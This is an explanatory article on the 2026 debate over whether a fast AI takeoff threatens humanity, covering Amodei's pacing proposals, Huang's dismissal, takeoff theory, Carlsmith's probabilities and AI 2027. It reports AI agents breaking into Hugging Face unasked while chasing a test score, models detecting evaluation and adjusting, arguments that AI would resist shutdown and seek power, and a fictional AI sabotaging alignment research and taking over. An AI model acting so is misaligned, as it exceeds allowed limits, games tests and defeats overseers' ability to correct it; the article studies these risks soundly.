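# The disagreement among technologists over whether a fast AI takeoff threatens humanity

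## What the two camps disagree about

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, that period lasts months or a few years, too short for governments and other institutions to adapt as they usually do. The concerned camp includes many researchers in and around the leading AI laboratories, who think a fast takeoff is likely enough and dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Industry doubters, among them executives, investors and engineers, reject the threat as unfounded or negligible. Gradualists accept that AI will be powerful but expect slower and more uneven change.

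The argument is about sixty years old, but until September 2026 it interested few people outside computer science and philosophy.

### One week in September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and left the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also reported his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

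Coxon's charge was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, and objected to private companies making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as their makers intend, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan" for superintelligence, though he rated the risk from current models as low.

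On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Because the forecast is about what a swarm could do, the absence of a takeover by then would not refute it.

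Rivals backed the call within hours. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had committed OpenAI to one of Amodei's proposals, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has a large AI business, had written "Dario is right".

Two days later Jensen Huang gave an interview on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. Huang runs Nvidia, a major supplier of the chips that power advanced AI. President Donald Trump telephoned during the interview, and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and he called the whole thing a hoax, according to *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026). The Straits Times, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone...* (2026), reports that Trump also suggested the push for a slower pace served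 political interests or China, and that Huang agreed with him.

Huang's position was less sweeping than the president's. He dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but he credited Coxon with "great courage" and, Scribner reports, said companies should pause or pace their work if they feel it is out of control. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day in a wider slump, as investors worried that a slowdown would cut spending on AI.

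### The terms

The people in this exchange sometimes used the same term to mean different things. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then does that work better still. Amodei says it has begun. Huang accepts the term too, but according to *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the interview, he applies it to a collection of techniques, such as training models on AI-generated data, which he thinks ordinary engineering controls can manage.

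Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. News reports often use the term more broadly, for any AI that exceeds human intelligence, and Huang uses it more broadly still, counting a self-driving car as superintelligent at driving. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. A misaligned system need not be hostile. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in by saying that its agents had gone to extreme lengths for the narrow goal of doing well on a test. An AI takeover would be AI systems gaining control that humans could not take back.

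A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures are hard to compare because people attach them to different events and deadlines. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans by 2036. Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade, about six years earlier. Someone else may include a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive, and set no deadline.

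### From Good to Christiano

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

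Much of the later quarrel concerns that condition and how long each round of redesign takes, which the passage does not specify. Suppose, for illustration, that the first round takes 12 months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, and only physical limits stop the improvement. If improvements get harder to find and each round takes one and a half times as long as the one before, the tenth round alone takes about 38 years. Good's logic holds in both cases, but only the first is a fast takeoff.

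In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and to spread among them by copying and trade, so that no single system would get far ahead. They disagreed mainly about where the acceleration would happen rather than how fast it would be, since Hanson allowed that a whole economy might accelerate sharply. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) has a section on this issue, which it frames as local versus distributed explosions, and ends by presenting the whole subject as an open problem. The issue matters for safety because the aims of one system would settle the outcome of a local explosion, while other systems and people would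 have a chance to resist in a distributed one.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. His scale, as set out on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, defines a fast takeoff as minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Most of the takeoffs people argued about in September 2026 would be moderate on this scale.

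Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic statistics in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

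The test rested on Christiano's claim that the world would already be in upheaval just before superintelligence arrived. He reasoned that a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have nearly as large an effect. He granted that nuclear weapons were the big exception to this pattern. Yudkowsky objected that the event might not show up in growth figures at all, because he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone, with no doubling to record. His objection to the test is fair even if his forecast is wrong, because output reflects the uses people have already found for AI, which can lag well behind its abilities.

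The word "slow" has caused confusion ever since. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that Christiano's term really means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of takeoff speeds, predicted, for example, about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In his review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the essayist Scott Alexander notes that people, himself included, used to call this sort of thing a slow takeoff. It is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast by the definition at the start of this section.

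### Three questions

Technologists disagree about three separate questions: how fast AI will improve, whether fast improvement would endanger humanity, and what anyone should do about it. People who agree on one often disagree on another.

The speed of a takeoff is connected to its danger. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a 2019 post, summarizes Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to align AI with human aims. Amodei makes a similar case for a slower pace. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it on alignment. But a fast takeoff is dangerous only if the systems are hard to control, and Huang denies that they are. He grants that companies can practise recursive self-improvement internally, but points out that they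 must still evaluate and test a product before they release it. Amodei worries about what can happen before release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

People who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. Coxon and Hubinger describe the risk in nearly the same words, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could learn little about the risks of capable models from the weak ones available then. He now wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to allow. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle, and he wants democratic governments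 to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He does not ask anyone to stop training models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further, with a bill that would suspend AI development until Congress creates a federal regulator.

Huang says the panic has set up a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He and Amodei are closer than the week's coverage suggested, since both think a company should hold back when it cannot control its systems. They disagree about whether AI companies are in that position now, and whether each company should decide for itself when to hold back.

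### More than two camps

Setting speed against danger gives four positions, and each has at least one prominent defender.

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Dario Amodei: recursive self-improvement, unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | Jensen Huang: human-level AI has in a sense arrived, and self-improvement is sound, controllable engineering |
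| **Slow or gradual** | Scott Alexander, on Davidson's model: progress can be "gradual, continuous, fast, and terrifying" | Yann LeCun: the alarm is "bullshit", and language models cannot lead to human-level AI |

None of the four fits perfectly. Huang belongs in the fast row because he agreed, when his interviewer asked, that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human ability, is here. But he then defined it field by field and mocked several forecasts of rapid change. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, attributes the dismissal of the alarm by LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, to his view that language models are too rudimentary to reach general intelligence. That leaves open what LeCun would think of a system built some other way. Alexander's entry belongs in the lower row only if "slow" means gradual. He compares the model to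 Mount Everest, where the height changes without sudden jumps but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

Siegler, a technology writer, belongs to neither camp. He thinks nobody knows what will happen, including the researchers who predict disaster and the skeptics who rule it out. His uncertainty doesn't mean he thinks the danger is small, and he still asks whether the risk is worth taking.

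Many of the people in the upper left cell are building the technology they warn about. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call, and Siegler also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who favor slowing down. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while a careful company that succeeds can push its competitors to be careful too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that if one company paused, less cautious rivals would take over the industry.

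Doubters see commercial motives here, but a company's conduct is poor evidence either way, because a laboratory head might keep building whether or not they believed the warning. Coxon pointed to a weakness in the reasoning itself. Anthropic's staff, he said, "believe no one else will act responsibly", but any laboratory that thinks itself the responsible one can reason the same way, and then all of them race. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in the same month, described colleagues who feel that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they may share in enormous harm if they continue.

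In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejected the idea that the odds are fixed. On that view, a person can consistently build AI and warn about it, provided they will sometimes wait. He also proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

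## The case that a fast takeoff threatens humanity

Amodei is among the more hopeful of those who are concerned, because he believes careful people can build this technology safely. Among the least hopeful are the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, who expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Both sides accept most of the same argument. AI can do the research that makes it far more capable than people. Training may leave it with aims nobody chose. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with power and without human interference. If this happens quickly, people will not have time to notice and fix their mistakes.

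MIRI's *The Problem* states the argument uncompromisingly. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave a more cautious version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a probability on each step.

### Human ability is no ceiling

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that machines free of the brain's limits could learn and reason much better than people. Chips and neurons do such different things that the ratio of their speeds is a poor guide to thinking speed, but the premise depends only on machines not sharing the brain's limits. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without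 access to any human games and surpassed every human player in three days.

The sharper disagreement is over how long AI would stay near the human level as it improves. MIRI's essay *The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were among the essay's critics in the comments on the forum LessWrong. One objection there was that the claim is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay admitted that the sentence was hyperbolic. The two sides then discussed a weaker claim, that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually fall behind within a few years.

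If AI stayed at a roughly human level for several years, researchers could study such systems and use them for safety work. One critic guessed that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI writer, doubts that there would be such a window. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or extra hardware, could carry AI past human scientists, so it would stay at their level for long only if it lacked all of them. Chess programs took decades to get from amateur to champion, which is evidence against his view, but they could not work on their own improvement.

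### AI can automate AI research

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and reading the results. An AI that did this work well could set off the feedback loop that Good described. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people. In one week, each would do about 190 years' worth of thinking.

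Thinking is only part of research, though. If half of a project's time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. MIRI grants the general point, noting that a car that goes 100 times faster doesn't let its owner shop for groceries 100 times faster, but argues that fast thinkers would find ways to need fewer tests. Programmers at Google test several designs a day because they can, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests cost so much. A superintelligence could treat every problem the way those designers treat a space probe. This is a good reason to expect experiments to slow a superintelligence less, but it doesn't establish how much less, and that determines whether the takeoff is fast.

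Amodei treats automation as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to make their chips work more efficiently and to write code that filters data. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human taking part or understanding what was happening. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement, and he thinks AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

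Carlsmith puts less weight on recursive self-improvement, because people might also develop dangerously capable AI through ordinary research. Showing that automated research runs into a bottleneck would therefore give a reason to expect more time, but would not answer the rest of the argument.

### Training may produce aims nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its aims into it. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, score its output, and let an algorithm change the numbers to raise the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano helped to invent, the scores reflect how highly people rate the model's answers. A model that aims to help people will get high ratings, but so will one that aims only to please the raters, as long as the raters cannot tell the difference.

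MIRI draws a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to spread their genes. The taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI's aims might likewise match its developers' wishes during training but differ from them later, when the system has new abilities or faces a new situation.

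Developers have advantages that natural selection lacked, since they choose the training data and can test and retrain a model. Carlsmith raises this point against the popular comparison that people should be as wary of building smarter machines as chimpanzees should have been of building humans. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. MIRI answers that developers can steer only the behavior they can see. Giving a person power in a board game while they know someone is watching doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. Christiano said in a November lecture in Toronto that AI systems can notice that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

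The camp is divided over how hard this problem is. MIRI considers the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade extraordinarily low. Amodei thinks that careful training, better ways of looking inside models and a willingness to hold them back could make the danger very small. Christiano expects better grading of AI's work to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single existing approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

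### Most aims are easier to reach with power

MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to explain why an AI with odd aims might not leave people alone. Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. Money, computers and influence would similarly help an AI pursue almost any goal in the wider world. People could get in its way by switching it off or changing its goal. Even without a survival instinct, it would have reason to resist them, because it couldn't achieve its goal while switched off. Carlsmith thinks AI would differ from other dangerous technology because it would actively work against efforts to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up.

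Amodei has objected that this reasoning contains a hidden assumption that the AI pursues one coherent, narrow goal to the exclusion of everything else. An AI with many loosely held motives, like most people's, might have little use for unlimited power. In the discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to one of Amodei's essays, a reader answers that people have argued carefully for this single-mindedness, rather than assuming it. MIRI argues that long projects keep running into obstacles, so only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish them, and companies want systems that do. This is better evidence that an AI would persist within a task than that it would have ambitions beyond it, since a system could overcome every obstacle to booking a flight and then stop.

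MIRI expects a superintelligence's pursuit of power to end in human extinction. It argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to remove people because they could build a rival AI, and that it could put the air, water and sunlight they depend on to other uses. Some optimists cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which a stronger party can still gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law does not hold when the stronger party has more to gain by force, and notes that people stopped trading with horses after they invented the car. Carlsmith's argument requires only that humans permanently lose power, which many people could survive.

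### Speed removes the time to repair mistakes

People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Carlsmith gives three reasons why a rapid rise in AI's abilities would make this harder. The world would have less experience of failures before the stakes became extreme, society would be in greater upheaval, and a small lead in time would become a large lead in ability. If AI advanced as far in a month as it used to in a year, a system three months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by three years of progress at the old rate.

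Christiano worries that a company could not safely stop partway. He told Patel that the leading laboratories have such weak security that if one delayed a powerful system, there is a good chance the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. A government that stepped in could face a different problem. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and spread confusion until an ordinary person could not tell whether the AI, the company or the government itself was to blame.

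Yudkowsky does not think a slower takeoff would solve the problem. In the comments on *The Problem*, he compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, what its keepers learn from the harmless baby has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. A critic replied that such lessons often do carry over, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that whether they do depends on how the new situation differs from the old one. Yudkowsky asked the critic to suppose that 24 things change once AI is able to take over. Researchers might see early signs of 12 of them in weaker systems and foresee six more, but the other six would still surprise them.

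The critic granted that an AI working against its makers would be a very serious problem, because it would have reason to behave well until it could win, and its earlier good behavior would prove little. Otherwise, the critic saw no particular reason for safety methods to fail just when a takeover becomes possible. The value of extra time therefore depends on the aims AI systems acquire in training.

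### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a fictional timeline in which a company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running about 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, so it does roughly a year's worth of human thinking every week, and human researchers can no longer keep up. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at its tasks, and it has not acquired the goals OpenBrain specified. Staff then find signs that it has been sabotaging research on aligning its successor.

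By this point China has stolen an earlier model and is only a couple of months behind, so OpenBrain could lose its lead if it pauses. In one ending, "race", the company continues, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government and the economy, and in 2030, once people are in its way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In the other, "slowdown", the company restricts Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee of humans keeps control.

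"AI 2027" was presented as one of many possible futures, and a story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong in its particulars. It is more useful as a check on whether the premises fit together. It also uses competition to explain why people who can see the danger might carry on, which the premises alone do not explain. The title has caused some misunderstanding. When the scenario came out, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI with the full range of human abilities, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were somewhat later.

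They have moved the dates several times since. Their group, the AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) made only slight changes in August. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) brought the forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They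 put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, the forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. But the error also counts against their model, and they could not settle on an explanation for it. METR's range is also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

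### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's version has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimates each one's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
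| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage or something comparable | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

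Multiplying the six probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. Expecting the technology sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because raising the 65% to 100% brings the product only to about 8%. Raising the 80% for incentives to 100% as well brings it to just under 10%. To exceed 10% using these six steps, he must also have become more pessimistic about whether people can align such systems or contain the ones that go wrong.

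Some members of the camp think that multiplying the probabilities of separate premises makes the estimate too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument split into more steps tends to look weaker. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledges the danger and adds that his figure is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. But he points out that people who estimate the probability of the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong.

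In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI reached a far higher probability than Carlsmith. He condensed the argument to three premises, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Having fewer premises explains little of the gap. Carlsmith would have needed about 96% at each of his six steps to reach 77%, but his figures for alignment and for losing control were both 40%. Soares also took the gap as a sign of real disagreement about AI.

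A related complaint is that Carlsmith multiplied the wrong probabilities. So8res (2022) argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most possible futures end in ruin, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Eli Lifland similarly suggested in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the calculation should start from what it takes to reach lasting safety. If safety needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have, the chance of safety is only 26%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one.

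These arguments show that the framing affects people's intuitions, but not that ruin is the default outcome. Someone who claims that many scenarios end in ruin still has to show that each one does. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if they are estimated honestly, and it lets a critic identify which estimate is wrong.

### How likely members of the camp think it is

Public estimates from the concerned camp range from about 10% to above 90%, but they describe different events.

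| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Human extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | None given | Above 90% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life for the reader, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war | 1 year | "Maybe 20%" |
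| Geoffrey Hinton, before MIRI's essay | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat" | None given | Above 50% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Above 10% |

Christiano gave the three-year figure in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense could leave survivors. His one-year figure, from the interview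 with Patel, allows for the chance that developers will slow down, and he would put it significantly higher if they continued at full speed. This helps to reconcile the two figures, because a steady 10% a year adds up to only 27% over three years, and an even chance over three years requires about 21% a year.

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Shlegeris's full statement. His 20% covers wars and released bioweapons as well as death or enslavement, so it is not a forecast of extinction. Hubinger's figure does refer to extinction, and 10% spread evenly over a decade comes to about 1% a year. But "above 10%" is only a minimum, and the risk need not be spread evenly, so the two men's estimates may be closer than the table suggests.

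Hinton's higher figure is five times his lower one and has no deadline. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he said at the lectures that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

These are all personal judgments, and the people making them are not a random sample. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it, and that this probably distorts his thinking in ways he cannot fully correct. Wennerberg, a blogger outside this group, accepts that the researchers are sincere but finds their calm hard to reconcile with what they say. He writes that most people who expected a serious chance of extinction next year would be distraught.

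### What they ask for

MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch". Governments would track specialized AI hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how.

Christiano's immediate, narrower request is that laboratories pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September but was speaking for himself. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he joined, he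 wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. His November essay proposes laws that would require evaluators inside each company, as he had earlier urged, along with risk assessments and outside testing. The laws would also let the government block dangerous models, even from internal use. To slow self-improvement, he wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Many people in Washington and San Francisco now like the idea of pacing AI, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it.

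Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve AI's abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects of both measures using the AI Futures Project's model. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the takeoff, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

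These medians come from the model that did not predict the autumn's acceleration, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. But he and his colleagues believe that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than weeks or months. The United States is not many years ahead of China. They therefore want American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, they would have the companies resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

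## Why industry figures doubt the threat

Jensen Huang says nobody should make estimates like Hubinger's. In several interviews in September 2026, he argued that researchers had invented their figures and that engineers could solve the real safety problems. Yann LeCun is just as dismissive, but mainly because he thinks the leading companies are building the wrong kind of machine. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks machines cannot want anything, including to harm us.

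| Reason for doubt | Who gives it | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot reach general intelligence | LeCun | That today's methods will produce a fast takeoff |
| Ordinary engineering can contain and test AI, even AI that improves itself | Huang, LeCun | That a fast takeoff would be dangerous |
| Machines have no drive to dominate | LeCun, Andreessen | That a fast takeoff would be dangerous |
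| Extinction estimates have no scientific basis, and earlier forecasts failed | Huang | That the estimates are evidence of danger |
| Warnings frighten people and delay the benefits of AI | Huang, LeCun, Andreessen | That raising the alarm helps |

### An estimate of zero

Huang told CBS News that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). At the All-In Summit, he had called the 10% figure made up. According to a Chinese transcript, Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), he thought it especially irresponsible because the public hears such numbers from educated people with the title of researcher. He repeated the complaint to the journalist Ezra Klein on September 23: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton had partly conceded the point in August, when he told CNN that such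 estimates amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

Huang is right that nobody has measured this probability. No past civilizations built superintelligence, so there are no outcomes to count, and Carlsmith's calculation multiplies six personal judgments. But if the evidence is too thin to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too thin to support zero. Under Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability, a person multiplies their starting odds by a number that reflects the new evidence. Odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied, so someone who truly held a 0% estimate could never revise it, whatever AI went on to do.

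Huang may have meant only that the chance is negligible, as people do when they say there is no chance of rain. He was talking about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, and a person could consistently expect almost no danger by 2030 and a good deal in the six years after. But Huang's view doesn't seem to depend on the date. In July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

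The claim that the risk is negligible also needs an argument. Nvidia verifies a new chip rather than assuming it works just because nobody has measured its chance of failing. Huang told Klein that about 80% of the company's effort goes into verification and 20% into design (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

Some critics have overstated the case against Huang. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that Huang had reversed himself, because he had earlier said companies should pause if they felt out of control and now wanted the industry to go as fast as it could. But Dina relied on an excerpt of the CBS interview. In the full version, Huang added "but not faster than we should," which fits his earlier advice. Dina's stronger point is that the AI companies themselves, which publish risk estimates and thresholds for dangerous abilities, do not claim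 that the risk is zero.

### The forecasts that failed

Huang called the record of those who predict doom "horrible". At All-In he listed predictions that AI would replace every radiologist within five years, write 90% of code within 6 to 12 months and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within 6 to 9 months. He said all of them had proved wrong. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and one of the hosts, said that researchers who knew more than everyone else had also made claims during the COVID-19 pandemic that turned out to be inaccurate. He described a contest between people who say to trust the experts and those who want to check their predictions first.

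Huang's list contains predictions about jobs, made by several different people. It is sensible to check such predictions and to discount the next forecast from someone with a bad record. But a person can be wrong about how soon hospitals will stop hiring radiologists and still be right about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The errors have also not all been on the side of alarm. If METR's November estimate is right, the AI Futures Project had expected too little acceleration.

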